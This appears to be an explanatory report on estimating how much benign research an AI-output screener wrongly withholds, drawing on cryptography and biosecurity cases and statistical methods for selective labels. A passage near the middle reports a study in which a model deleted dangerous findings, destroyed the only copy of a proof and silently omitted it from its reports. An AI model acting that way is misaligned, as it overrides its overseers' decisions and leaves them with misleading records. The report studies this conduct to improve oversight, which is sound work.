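# Estimating the value lost in AI research outputs that screeners withheld

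## How research by AI agents is screened, and what is known about work held back

AI agents are programs, based on large language models, that carry out long tasks with little supervision. They can take a research question, read the literature, write and run code, test ideas and draft a paper. Some of what they find could also help someone break into computer networks or make a weapon. A developer who wants to release the useful results without the dangerous ones can isolate the agents and check each result before it goes out. This screening will sometimes let dangerous papers through and sometimes hold back harmless, useful ones. The harm from a dangerous paper may become visible, but nobody outside learns what a withheld paper contained, so the loss appears in no statistics. Statisticians and economists have developed methods for similar problems, and these offer some ways to estimate the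 size of the loss.

### The closed facility

In the arrangement this report covers, a company or a government runs the agents in a closed facility, on computers with no connection to the outside world. The agents are given research questions, data and published literature, and at the end they hand over a paper, code, or both. Nothing else may leave, so nobody outside can query the agents, download the model or read the agents' working notes.

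A screener, which can be a person, another AI model or a panel, reads each output and decides whether to release it. The screener looks for content that would help with a biological, chemical or cyber attack. Code needs a separate check because running it can do harm even if the accompanying paper is harmless.

Parts of this arrangement already exist. In October 2026 OpenAI released more than 300 mathematical results that, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders*, came from an internal model, which outsiders did not get. A closed facility would go further, because its agents would have no network connection and every output would have to pass the screener. Some people in the field may come to want that. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, reported that some leading researchers, including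 some inside the AI companies, question whether companies should release certain future models or even use them internally. If a company judges a model too dangerous to release, outsiders can benefit only from its papers and code, so the screener's errors matter much more.

### Dual-use results and the screener's options

Screening is harder because the same result can often serve both a beneficial purpose and a harmful one. Research with such results is called dual-use. The National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), the proceedings of a workshop, includes an example. Companies that make DNA to order compare each order with known dangerous sequences. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, one of these companies, described a test with Microsoft which showed that AI tools could alter protein sequences enough to get past some of the screening systems.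 DNA companies can use that finding to repair their systems, but attackers can also learn from it that the gap exists.

Most knowledge is dual-use to some degree, so a screener has to weigh a paper's likely benefits and harms rather than rely on that label. An output is hazardous if we should expect its release to do more harm than good, and benign if we should expect the opposite. A benign output may therefore contain something that a criminal could use. For example, a paper that describes a flaw in hospital software is probably benign if hospitals can repair the flaw faster than attackers can exploit it. Otherwise, it is probably hazardous.

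The screener can release an output as it stands, ask for changes, delay it, restrict it to approved readers, or withhold it from everyone. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) is an example of work released as it stands. It describes two attacks that the company's researchers found with an AI model, one on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and one on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected any system in production.

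Twist and Microsoft revised their report at length before publishing it. Diggans told the workshop that reviewers disagreed widely about the danger, and that those with the lowest tolerance for risk tended to have outsized influence, because information was removed until every reviewer was satisfied. This procedure gives each reviewer a veto, so adding reviewers can only make the screen stricter. Diggans also pointed out that nobody could check who was right, because nobody can make the proteins in a laboratory to test how well they work as weapons. Review went more smoothly for Nick Sofroniew of EvolutionaryScale, a company that builds AI models of proteins. The company asked its reviewers to concentrate on concrete, immediate risks, and they agreed fairly easily. Two cases involving different products prove little, but they suggest that the strictness of a screen depends partly on what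 its operators ask reviewers to do.

Changing an output instead of withholding it can also reduce its value. EvolutionaryScale left millions of viral sequences out of the data for its model ESM-3. The model remained useful for most purposes but became worse at some tasks, such as predicting viral fitness, and Sofroniew acknowledged that this reduced its scientific value for people who study viruses or develop vaccines. A count of withheld outputs would miss this loss because the model was released.

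Research can be delayed or restricted to many different degrees. The workshop's speakers mentioned staged releases, access for vetted partners only, and access through a controlled interface that lets people use a tool without having a copy. In a more unusual compromise, Google published a proof that it had a quantum circuit for attacking elliptic curve cryptography but did not reveal the circuit, according to Aaronson in *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*. For counting purposes, a withheld output is a finished paper or piece of code that the screener did not release, or released only to approved readers. Restricted work counts as withheld, however many approved readers there are, because the public cannot build on it.

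### Cryptography in late 2026

The best evidence that AI companies hold back research comes from cryptography, and it reached the public through a confusing mix of leaks, rumours and official statements. Modern encryption depends on certain mathematical problems being very hard to solve, so a company whose models solve hard mathematical problems may eventually find a way to read other people's messages. The Information reported that OpenAI's October release had already alarmed some leading cryptographers.

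On 25 November the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson made the suspicion public in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), writing that he was "virtually certain", from several reliable sources, that the laboratories were holding back one or more cryptographic "bombshells". He was much less sure what they were, and worried that the details had changed in the retelling. Two days later, in *Every call* (2026), he wrote that he had specific information about a coming theoretical breakthrough that would not endanger any system in use. He had also heard many rumours of breaks that would be dangerous, but had no specific information about them. Basu and Sabin reported the first post on 28 November and added that AI had not publicly broken any widely used modern encryption.

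John D. Cook, a consultant in applied mathematics and data privacy, gave a reason for doubt the same day in *Cryptography in the Age of AI* (Cook, 2026). He granted that the conspicuous absence of cryptography from the fields in which AI had recently produced published proofs was some evidence of secrecy. But he argued that breaking encryption takes a new idea, and that proving a theorem most mathematicians already believe, such as the Riemann hypothesis, doesn't do it. The distinction is a good one, but it is less reassuring than it might seem, because AI systems had by then produced new ideas of roughly the relevant kind. As Aaronson noted, the October results included a new upper bound on the computational complexity of matrix multiplication, and such a bound describes what a better algorithm can do.

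The first breakthrough to be published was a harmless one, which Anthropic announced on 30 November. The results concerned lattice cryptography, a leading family of methods meant to withstand future quantum computers. Several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) had received them on 16 November, and the group gives its view in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The main result is a quantum algorithm whose advantage appears only as the problems grow very large. It is impractical at the sizes in use, since an attack on even the smallest versions of the current American standards would need far more than 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations. According to Matishak and Martin's *Feds* (2026), the US government also saw the findings before publication.

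Anthropic restricted the work to approved readers for about two weeks and then published it. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, could not see why the company had not released the paper once the rumours began, given that there was no imminent threat. As a quantum computing theorist, he mostly wanted to know how the algorithm worked, since he expected it to be a significant advance in quantum algorithms generally. The delay did real but small harm, because other theorists could not start building on the result for two weeks. It also gave the reviewers time to estimate the resources the attack would need, so on the day of the announcement they could tell everyone to carry on moving to post-quantum encryption. Without that advice, some organisations might have read the news as a reason to stop. The secrecy was imperfect. One of the cryptographers whom Anthropic had briefed posted a hash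 of the paper's title, a digital fingerprint that would let him prove later that he had known it, and an outsider recovered the title by having AI models guess at it.

The more dangerous rumours then proved to have some basis. On 2 December three US agencies, among them the National Security Agency, said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use, but that these did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". Matishak and Martin noted at the time that it was unclear whether the agencies meant the lattice results. Sabin and Olson (2026) reported in *Do not ignore this. Do not underestimate it* that eight large technology companies backed the government's call for faster upgrades after private briefings. When pressed on what administrators should assume is affected, Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare and one of those briefed,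 named RSA and elliptic curve cryptography, which together protect much of the web.

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement that removed the ambiguity (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had reported these to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. The weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers, do not affect the new post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public, but both companies are moving their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

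That confirms the core of what Aaronson had heard. Part of Cook's doubt remains, since a weakness in the mathematics need not lead to a practical break. We can still only guess how severe the weaknesses are, because Prince's remark points to the affected systems but gives no technical account. There is a decent case that the companies were right to withhold the details, which would help attackers at once, while defenders need months or years to replace their systems. But secrecy is also risky because, as Sabin and Olson observed, an unpublished attack is valuable to foreign intelligence services.

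### Counting what nobody outside can see

The public learned of the cryptographic cases because they were dramatic enough for experts to gossip about them and governments to issue warnings. An overcautious screener could stop a modest paper on enzyme stability without prompting any rumours or warnings, and the loss of such papers is what needs estimating. The cryptographic cases therefore show that companies hold work back, but they cannot be used to calculate how often a screener errs.

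The statements of November and December 2026 are announcements about particular findings. An audit would instead report how many outputs a screener held back over some period, the grounds for each decision, and how many of those outputs a second, independent reader would have released. CIRG made a more limited request when it urged AI companies to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted attack and how much effort they had spent on each. That would put unsuccessful attempts on record beside successful ones, but it would not reveal how much harmless work a screener had stopped.

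The value of withheld research is hard to estimate mainly because there is no record of how people used it. When a paper is public, other researchers cite it, correct it and build on it, companies turn it into products, and criminals occasionally misuse it. These events are evidence about whether releasing it was a good idea. Without such evidence, outsiders can't distinguish a brilliant withheld paper from a worthless one. Screeners learn little from their own caution for the same reason. They may find out that an output they released was hazardous if someone misuses it and an investigator traces the source, but they will never hear from patients whom a withheld paper would have helped.

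As a hypothetical example, suppose the agents in a closed facility produce 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are hazardous and 9,900 are benign. The screener withholds 95 of the hazardous outputs and 495 of the benign ones.

| | Withheld | Released | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hazardous | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Benign | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

The screener withholds only 5% of the benign outputs, yet 84% of the outputs it withholds are benign, because benign outputs far outnumber dangerous ones. In practice, nobody has this table. People outside the facility have only the 9,410 released outputs and whatever they can learn from using them. The screener also has the 590 outputs it withheld, each of which it classified as too dangerous to release.

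## What counts as wrongly withheld

The screener in the example withheld only 5% of all benign outputs, which is the figure a company defending it would cite. A critic would cite the share of withheld outputs that were benign, which was 84%. Both figures are correct because they have different denominators.

### Two rates from one table

The false-positive rate is the number of benign outputs the screener withheld divided by the number of all benign outputs, here 495 / 9,900, or 5%. The benign share of the withheld is the same 495 divided by the number of all withheld outputs, here 495 / 590, or 84%.

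The false-positive rate is the chance that a harmless paper is withheld, so it matters to someone hoping for a new treatment. A cleared expert, a specialist authorized to read withheld outputs under security rules, sees only those outputs, so she would observe the benign share, which is the fraction of them that are harmless.

The benign share depends heavily on how common hazardous outputs are. Suppose only 10 of the 10,000 outputs are hazardous instead of 100, and the screener still catches 95% of the hazardous outputs and stops 5% of the benign ones. On average it now withholds 9.5 hazardous outputs and 499.5 benign ones, so the benign share rises to 98%.

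| Hazardous outputs in 10,000 | Hazardous withheld (average) | Benign withheld (average) | False-positive rate | Benign share of the withheld |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 950 | 450 | 5% | 32% |
| 100 | 95 | 495 | 5% | 84% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 499.5 | 5% | 98% |

In general, let h be the share of all outputs that are hazardous, d the share of hazardous outputs that the screener catches, and f the false-positive rate. Then

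benign share of the withheld = f(1 − h) / [f(1 − h) + dh].

With h = 0.01, d = 0.95 and f = 0.05, the benign share of withheld outputs is 0.0495 / 0.059, or 84%. As hazardous outputs become rarer, dh approaches zero and the benign share approaches 100% for any screener that makes false positives. An expert who finds almost nothing dangerous among the withheld outputs therefore can't conclude that the screener is bad, because a good screener could get the same result in a field with few dangers.

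The false-positive rate can also mislead by falling when the screener has released none of the withheld papers. Suppose the facility also sets its agents 9,900 routine geometry problems, and the screener releases every result. The number of benign outputs doubles to 19,800 and the false-positive rate halves to 2.5%, although all 495 papers are still withheld. An average across fields can also hide a high rate in one of them. Suppose instead that all 495 false positives came from virology, where the agents had produced 990 benign papers. The screener would be stopping half of that field's harmless work while the facility truthfully reported an overall rate of 5%. A facility should therefore report the rate for each field.

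A facility that has measured the benign share can use it to estimate the false-positive rate. It knows that it withheld 590 outputs and released 9,410. A benign share of 84% means that about 495 of the withheld outputs were false positives. If the facility treats all the released outputs as benign, the rate is 495 / (495 + 9,410), which is still 5.0% to one decimal place. The five misses barely change the result. An outsider who doesn't know how many outputs the screener withheld can't do this calculation.

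### Three standards of error

The arithmetic depends on someone being able to tell which outputs were benign. But people can mean different things when they say a screener got a decision wrong. The screener may have misapplied the rule (misapplication), correctly applied a rule that is too broad (overbreadth), or made a decision that looked right at the time but later proved wrong (hindsight error).

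Misapplication is the easiest to check. If the rule forbids instructions for growing a dangerous microbe, and the screener stops a paper that merely mentions the microbe, a second reader with the same rule book can spot the mistake without asking whether the rule is sensible. Misapplications and false positives are therefore different. If a lax rule permits a hazardous paper and the screener stops it anyway, the screener has misapplied the rule without producing a false positive.

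To find overbreadth, a reader has to set the rule aside and ask whether release would have done more good than harm, which is a much harder question. The National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) explains that even when we know which outcome we want to avoid, such as someone using a paper to cause an outbreak, we can't say how probable it is. Some breadth may also be intentional. A developer might accept extra false positives because it thinks a miss would do far more harm, and Anthropic has deliberately over-blocked for the sake of safety. Intentional false positives still belong in the count, because otherwise the developer can't know how much value is lost through its caution.

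Botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known, provides a good real example of hindsight error. In 2013 researchers isolated what seemed to be a new type from a case of infant botulism. Antitoxins failed to neutralise it in the standard mouse test. According to *The Novel Clostridial Neurotoxin Produced by Strain IBCA10-7060*, a research antitoxin also failed, even at 595 parts to one part of toxin. The case for secrecy was strong because the poison seemed untreatable, and the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published the work only after the researchers agreed to leave out the toxin's genetic sequence.

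Later work showed that existing antitoxins could neutralise the toxin after all. *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins* recounts that it was a hybrid of two known types, though antitoxins were between 20 and more than 500 times less efficient against it than against the usual toxins. So the main reason for the secrecy turned out to be mistaken, but some of the danger remained. The people who removed the sequence made a reasonable decision on the evidence they had, so it would be unfair to score it as a blunder, even though some value seems to have been lost.

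Whether an output counts as benign depends on what we should *expect* from releasing it, given the evidence we have. A paper that the screener withheld under an overbroad rule is a false positive from the start. A paper that looked dangerous on good evidence becomes a false positive only on the day new evidence shows it is safe, and only if the screener keeps withholding it.

A false-positive rate therefore needs a date, and a fair audit has to account for what the screener knew when making the decision. Screeners could help by recording at that point what harm they feared and roughly how likely they thought it was. Otherwise, an auditor who knows the outcome will struggle to tell whether a decision was careless or unlucky.

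### Applying the standards to hard cases

Suppose the agents design a vaccine that protects against many strains of influenza. To test it, they work out how to alter the virus so that it escapes older vaccines, and they describe the method in their paper. The facility's rule is to withhold any paper that describes how to help a pathogen evade immunity.

A screener who withholds this paper has applied the rule correctly. Whether the rule is too broad depends on the screener's other options. If the screener can only release or withhold the whole paper, withholding may be right, because the method might do more harm than the vaccine does good. If the screener can remove the method and release the rest, withholding the whole paper keeps a vaccine from the public without improving safety. The paper as a whole is hazardous, but most of its contents are benign, so the rule is at fault for allowing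 only two outcomes.

Experts may disagree about the same paper. In 2011 two research groups submitted papers on bird flu viruses that they had modified to spread through the air between ferrets. An American advisory board recommended removing details of the methods, while a World Health Organization panel supported full publication because of its value to public health. Michael Imperiale of the University of Michigan, a founding member of the board, told the National Academies workshop that the journals, the researchers and the National Institutes of Health did not follow the board's initial advice. The Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* says that maximising security can damage public health, and vice versa. An auditor who asks two panels about papers like these may well get different answers, and should report both.

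A factoring algorithm looks simpler. Much of the encryption on the web relies on nobody being able to quickly find the prime factors of a very large number. Finding them amounts to decryption, according to Scientific American. A paper that shows how to do this quickly for numbers of the size in use is hazardous under any sensible rule. If the screener withheld it, mathematicians would lose an important result, but the screener would have made no error, and the result wouldn't count towards the value lost, which covers only benign outputs.

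A broad rule can wrongly withhold weaker results in the same field. Suppose the rule is to withhold any advance in attacking a cipher. Anthropic published two attacks in July 2026. One, which its model took 60 hours to find, effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, which had survived two years of expert review. The other was 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, but it worked only against a weakened version of AES. Neither threatened systems in use, but the rule would stop both papers. It would also stop a record such as Eric Lu's factoring of an RSA number far smaller than those that protect real messages. A screener who withheld all three would have followed the rule perfectly and produced three false positives. A narrower rule, covering only attacks that work at the sizes in use, would release them and still stop the fast factoring algorithm.

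A paper about a software flaw can go from hazardous to benign without any change to its text. In October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language behind roughly 70% of the web, issued emergency repairs for two critical flaws that security researchers had found with the help of AI. Some organisations took their websites offline as attempts to exploit the flaws surged, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Restricts AI Research Into Breaking Encryption* (2026). If agents in a closed facility had found the same flaws a month earlier and written a paper about them, the screener would have been right to withhold it then, and probably also in the first days after the repair, while many sites were still exposed. Once nearly everyone had installed the repair, the paper would mostly be useful for teaching programmers what to avoid.

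If no one rereads the withheld pile, outputs that have become harmless build up in it. Suppose that 20 of the 95 hazardous outputs in the running example become harmless within a year. The pile then contains 515 benign outputs out of 590, so the benign share rises from 84% to 87%. The false-positive rate rises from 5% to 5.2% (515 out of 9,920), even though the screener has made no new decisions that year.

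Encryption should be treated differently from PHP here, because spies can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them when they have the means. The National Security Agency says that adversaries are already recording them, as Sabin (2026) reported in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*. Upgrading encryption protects only messages sent afterward, so a fast factoring algorithm would stay hazardous until the secrets in the recorded messages no longer mattered.

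Outputs can also become more dangerous, because later developments can turn low-risk information into high-risk information, as Feilim Mac Gabhann of Johns Hopkins University pointed out at the National Academies workshop. A screener can release a withheld paper at any time, but no one can take back a paper once it is public. So a facility can correct many of its hindsight errors by rereading the withheld papers every year or so, but only those where it was too cautious.

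### Cuts, delays and restricted access

Much real screening falls between releasing an output and withholding it, the only two outcomes considered so far. After the bird flu controversy, the American Society for Microbiology, which publishes scientific journals, set up a committee to give worrying papers an extra review. Imperiale told the National Academies workshop that no paper had yet been rejected over biosafety or biosecurity, although the society had asked researchers to change their manuscripts.

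If we counted only rejections, we would conclude that this committee had caused science no loss. That might be nearly true if the researchers removed a few sentences nobody needed, but it would be badly wrong if they removed a protocol that other laboratories needed to repeat the work. The botulinum papers would also go uncounted, because the journal published them.

One way to handle cuts is to treat the removed passage as a separate item. The paper counts as released, the passage counts as withheld, and the auditor asks whether restoring the passage would do more good than harm. In the vaccine case it would not, so the cut was not an error. It would have been an error for the screener to also remove the table of doses out of general nervousness.

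Suppose that the screener in the running example cut something harmless and useful from 600 of the 9,405 benign outputs that it released. It would then have withheld all or part of 1,095 benign outputs, or 11% of them, which is more than double the official rate. But that figure overstates the loss if the cuts were small. If every output were equally valuable and each cut removed a tenth of an output's value, the 600 cuts would remove as much value as withholding 60 whole outputs. Added to the 495 outputs withheld whole, that makes a total loss equal to 555 outputs, or 5.6% of the benign total. The clearest approach is to keep the false-positive rate at 5%, counting only outputs withheld whole, and to report the cuts beside it with an estimate of the value they removed.

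Cutting out the sensitive part works better for papers than for code, because a paper usually still makes sense without one method, while a program may be useless without the function that worries the screener. Jim Brase of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory told the workshop that with some products, such as a system for designing biological molecules, people either have access or they don't. He also doubted that anyone could control who uses a product after its first release. We should therefore expect screeners to withhold code in full more often than papers, and a single rate for both would hide this difference.

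As with hindsight error, a count that includes delayed outputs needs to specify a date. A count of withheld outputs on 20 November would have included Anthropic's lattice results, but a count on 1 December would not. Counting the days each benign output was unavailable would capture such delays without making a two-week pause look as bad as permanent secrecy. Restricted access calls for a similar adjustment, since approved readers can still use the work and the loss is smaller than if nobody could.

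Imperiale worried that researchers turned away by a strict journal will try others until one accepts the paper. That is bad for security, but it limits the value lost to a journal's false positives, because a harmless paper can usually be published elsewhere. Agents in a closed facility can't submit their papers elsewhere, so this limit doesn't apply to them.

### Research that never reaches the screener

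A count of withheld outputs starts with finished papers and code, but some losses happen before any output exists. Around the end of November 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had told researchers to stop using the company's AI on mathematical or algorithmic problems that might break cryptography. The Free Press Journal, reporting second-hand, adds that Chen feared a breakthrough could "melt the internet". OpenAI had not confirmed the report. Staff were told only to avoid putting such questions to the models and running their own open-ended research with them, so the instruction did not end the company's work on cryptography.

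The instruction reportedly covered lattice cryptography. The news came out the same day Anthropic published its lattice results, which threatened no system in use. We don't know whether OpenAI's models would have found anything similar. If so, the instruction prevented some harmless and interesting research, but no screener withheld that research because it was never produced.

A facility could even lower its false-positive rate by no longer asking questions in sensitive fields. Suppose that all 100 hazardous outputs and all 495 false positives in the running example came from a few such fields, where the agents produced 1,500 outputs in total. If the facility stops asking questions in those fields, its screener withholds nothing and its false-positive rate falls to zero. But the world loses all 1,400 benign outputs from those fields, including 905 that the screener used to release. Anyone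 who rewards a facility for a low false-positive rate should check whether it has stopped asking questions in some fields.

Still, deciding early has an advantage, because an experiment that is never run has no results to leak. Imperiale argued at the workshop that publication is far too late to stop dangerous research, and Richard Sever of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Press agreed that risk analysis should begin much sooner. But an earlier decision makes the loss harder to estimate, because less is known about what the research would have found. A facility could at least record the questions it declined to ask and why. If outsiders later published harmless answers to some of them, the record would show that the facility had probably given up something of value.

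The agents themselves may also drop findings. In *GPT-5.6 won't be Oppenheimer*, Kezin, hronir and Chua (November 2026) tested how AI models treat dangerous discoveries. They told each model that it was an autonomous research agent, that it had made and verified a discovery, and that no human could find the same thing in a lifetime. They also told it that it had to report its progress to an organisation, that it could send no other messages, and that the reports often leaked to the military. Each prompt contained one main finding and two or three additional ones, all from mathematics, biology or physics. Many of the main findings were dual-use, such as a fast way to factor large numbers, but no prompt described them as dangerous.

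GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, left the dangerous finding out of 93% of its reports. In 57% of the episodes it deleted the finding and did not report it. In one of these it destroyed the only copy of the factoring proof, read through the routine files and then reported only the ordinary results. But one of its reports recommended treating the factoring result as a top priority. The other three models, Astra, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, rarely deleted the finding and reported every deletion.

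We cannot infer from these percentages how often agents in a real facility would delete their work. The models had only read that they had done the research, and an agent that has spent weeks on a proof might treat it differently. The scenario also gave them unusually strong reasons to destroy the finding, since nobody else would ever discover it and any report might reach the military. In a closed facility, a screener would review the agents' work before release, and an agent that knew this might leave the decision to the screener. But Kezin and colleagues have shown that at least one widely used model will sometimes make the decision itself and keep quiet about it, which is reason enough to doubt the facility's records.

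A deleted finding would not appear among the 590 withheld outputs or the 9,410 released ones. If it was hazardous, deleting it prevented its release, as screening should, but also denied the facility the chance to warn the people at risk. If it was benign, the loss is the same as from a false positive but leaves less trace, because a cleared expert can't reread it later, as they could a withheld paper. A fairly cheap remedy is for the facility to copy everything the agents write to storage that they can't alter, and have someone compare a sample of those copies with the papers that reach the screener.

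## Why the record of released work cannot give the error rate

Even if a facility keeps a copy of everything its agents write, it learns what happens only to the outputs it releases. The screener withheld 590 outputs because they looked different from the 9,410 it released, so we have no reason to expect the two groups to be alike. We therefore can't justify the easiest way to estimate the screener's errors, which is to study the released outputs and assume that the withheld ones resemble them.

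### Outcomes that depend on an earlier decision

The record of released work has a selective labels problem, meaning that we see outcomes only for the cases that a past decision let through. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) explains this with bail. The court learns whether a defendant would come back for trial only if the judge releases him, so its records don't show when a judge has jailed someone who would have come back.

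Banks have the same problem with the loan applicants they reject. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) describes two common responses. One is to study only the approved borrowers, which can be highly misleading. The other, which lenders call reject inference, is to guess how the rejected applicants would have done, for instance by extrapolating from the approved ones.

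Medical statisticians met this problem much earlier. Many patients who take a screening test never have the definitive test that would show whether the result was right. Begg and Greenes warned in *Biometrics* in 1983 that leaving these patients out can seriously bias estimates of a test's accuracy. This is called verification bias. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, a review of 112 studies in major medical journals found it in 54% of them.

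Cronin and Vickers (2008) give an example in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*. A clinic scans 500 people for cancer, and 100 of the scans look abnormal. Of those 100 people, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 people with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of them have cancer. If we count only people who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But the 40 people who had a biopsy after a normal scan stand for 400, so about 50 people with normal scans probably have cancer. Likewise, the 75 who had a biopsy after an abnormal scan stand for 100, which gives about 67 cancers in that group. The scan therefore caught only 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%.

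This correction assumes that, within each group, nothing else that predicts cancer affected who had a biopsy. It is also sensitive to small changes in the number of cancers found in people with normal scans. If their biopsies had found 2 cancers, the corrected figure would be 77%, and with only 1 it would be 87%.

A closed facility can't use even this correction. In medicine, the people with positive results usually get the biopsy, so doctors discover false alarms but not missed cancers. A closed facility has outcomes only for the outputs that passed the screen, so it can't discover its false alarms. The correction scales up results from the few people in each group who had a biopsy, but none of the 590 withheld outputs has an outcome to scale up.

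### Harm from released work is hard to trace

Research is a harder case than bail or lending because we may learn little even when work is released. A court finds out whether a released defendant appears, and a lender finds out whether a borrower repays. But a criminal might use a paper ten years after its publication, and has no reason to cite it. Investigators may never learn which paper helped, or whether the criminal could have managed without it.

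Harm can also be too rare to show up. Suppose each of the 5 hazardous outputs the screener missed has a 2% chance per year of leading to a misuse that someone traces back to it. There is a 90% chance that a year passes without any such case, and the screener would then seem to have missed nothing.

*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), a study of how to assess decisions, points out that outcomes depend partly on luck. Even a perfect record of outcomes would therefore not settle which outputs were benign. For example, a paper with a 1% chance of causing an epidemic would probably do no visible damage but would still be hazardous.

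Benefits leave better records than harms, but records of benefits can also mislead. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) discusses models that help child-abuse hotline staff. The models predict whether the authorities will remove a child from the home, because that outcome is recorded. They may miss at-risk children who need a different kind of help. A citation count would similarly miss a paper that engineers use every day but never cite.

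### What can be said without an audit

Suppose the facility has somehow learned that exactly 5 of its released outputs were hazardous. We could then work out how high or low its error rates could be. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, traces this approach to his 1989 paper. He recommends that researchers with missing data first work out every answer consistent with their observations, and only then add assumptions.

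Let b be the number of benign outputs among the 590 withheld. The facility released 9,405 benign outputs, so

false-positive rate = b / (b + 9,405)

benign share of the withheld = b / 590.

Without an audit, the number of benign outputs among those withheld, b, could be anything from 0 to 590. If every withheld output was hazardous, the false-positive rate and the benign share of withheld outputs are both zero. If every one was benign, the false-positive rate is 590 / 9,995, or 5.9%, and the benign share is 100%.

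| | Lowest possible | True value in the example | Highest possible |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| False-positive rate | 0% | 5.0% | 5.9% |
| Benign share of the withheld | 0% | 84% | 100% |
| Share of hazardous outputs caught | 0% | 95% | 99.2% |

The false-positive rate has a narrow range because its denominator includes 9,405 outputs known to be harmless. The other two figures depend almost entirely on outputs whose status is unknown. A facility with no audit can therefore correctly report that it withholds at most 5.9% of harmless work without knowing whether its screener has ever caught anything dangerous.

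The 5.9% ceiling doesn't depend much on the number of misses. If 500 of the released outputs had been hazardous instead of 5, the ceiling would rise only to 6.2%. More data wouldn't narrow the ranges either, because each new batch would include more withheld outputs with unknown outcomes. A facility that produced ten million outputs in the same proportions would get the same ranges.

A modest assumption can greatly narrow the range of possible answers. In *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, Manski and Molinari (2020) asked what share of people in Illinois had caught the coronavirus by 6 April 2020, when the state had tested only about 0.5% of its population. The data alone allowed almost any answer. They then assumed that the infection rate was no higher among untested people than among tested ones, which was plausible because most people needed symptoms or a known contact to get a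 test. This assumption and another about the tests' accuracy lowered the upper limit to 52%.

The equivalent assumption here is that withheld outputs are at least as likely to be hazardous as released ones. Hardly anyone would dispute this, but it barely limits how many withheld outputs could be benign. Of the 9,410 released outputs, 5 were hazardous, so the assumption implies only that at least 0.05% of the withheld ones were, and up to 99.95% could still be benign.

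### A low rate can hide a large loss

The 5.9% ceiling limits only the number of benign outputs withheld, not their value. Suppose that 10 of the 9,900 benign outputs are each worth 1,000 times as much as an ordinary one, and that the screener withholds 495 benign outputs, a false-positive rate of 5%. If it releases all 10 of the valuable outputs, the false positives contain 2.5% of the total value. If it withholds 8 of the 10, the false positives contain 43%.

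We should take the second possibility seriously, because what makes a result useful can also make it look threatening. A better way to deliver genes into human cells could cure diseases, but it would alarm a screener far more than a paper confirming what everyone already believed.

*Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (Manski, 2003) shows that the range for an average depends on the lowest and highest values a missing case could take. A rate can be bounded because each case counts as either 0 or 1, but the value of a withheld paper has no obvious maximum, so the bounding approach can't give an upper limit on the value lost without further assumptions.

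### Predicting the withheld from the released

A facility needs stronger assumptions to narrow the ranges, but stronger assumptions make its conclusions less credible. Manski calls this the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

A model trained on the released outputs can reliably predict which withheld ones were benign only if withheld and released outputs that look alike in the data are equally likely to be benign. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random", and Manski thinks it is rarely credible outside an ideal experiment. In its crudest form, it means applying the hazard rate of the released outputs to the 590 withheld ones. This gives an estimate of 0.3 hazardous outputs among them, when the true number is 95.

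A more careful model can also fail badly. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three AI models to rank heart disease risk from electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. The electrocardiograms came from emergency patients whose doctors had ordered an invasive heart test. Among such patients, the models ranked risk fairly well, scoring 0.74 to 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Among patients whom doctors had not tested, they scored 0.38 to 0.48, worse than guessing.

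Part of the drop may be due to a change in what the researchers measured. The untested patients had no test results, so the researchers looked at whether they had serious heart problems within 30 days. But models trained only on kinds of heart disease that show up clearly on an electrocardiogram still scored about 0.7, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The researchers attribute the drop to doctors having information the models lacked. Doctors sent some patients with normal-looking recordings for the test because of their symptoms or blood results, and these patients were more likely to be ill. The models could therefore learn to associate normal-looking recordings with disease.

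A screener could cause a similar distortion if it released papers about toxins only when they also described an antidote. A model trained on the topics of the released papers alone would learn that toxin papers are safe, and would classify the withheld ones as safe too.

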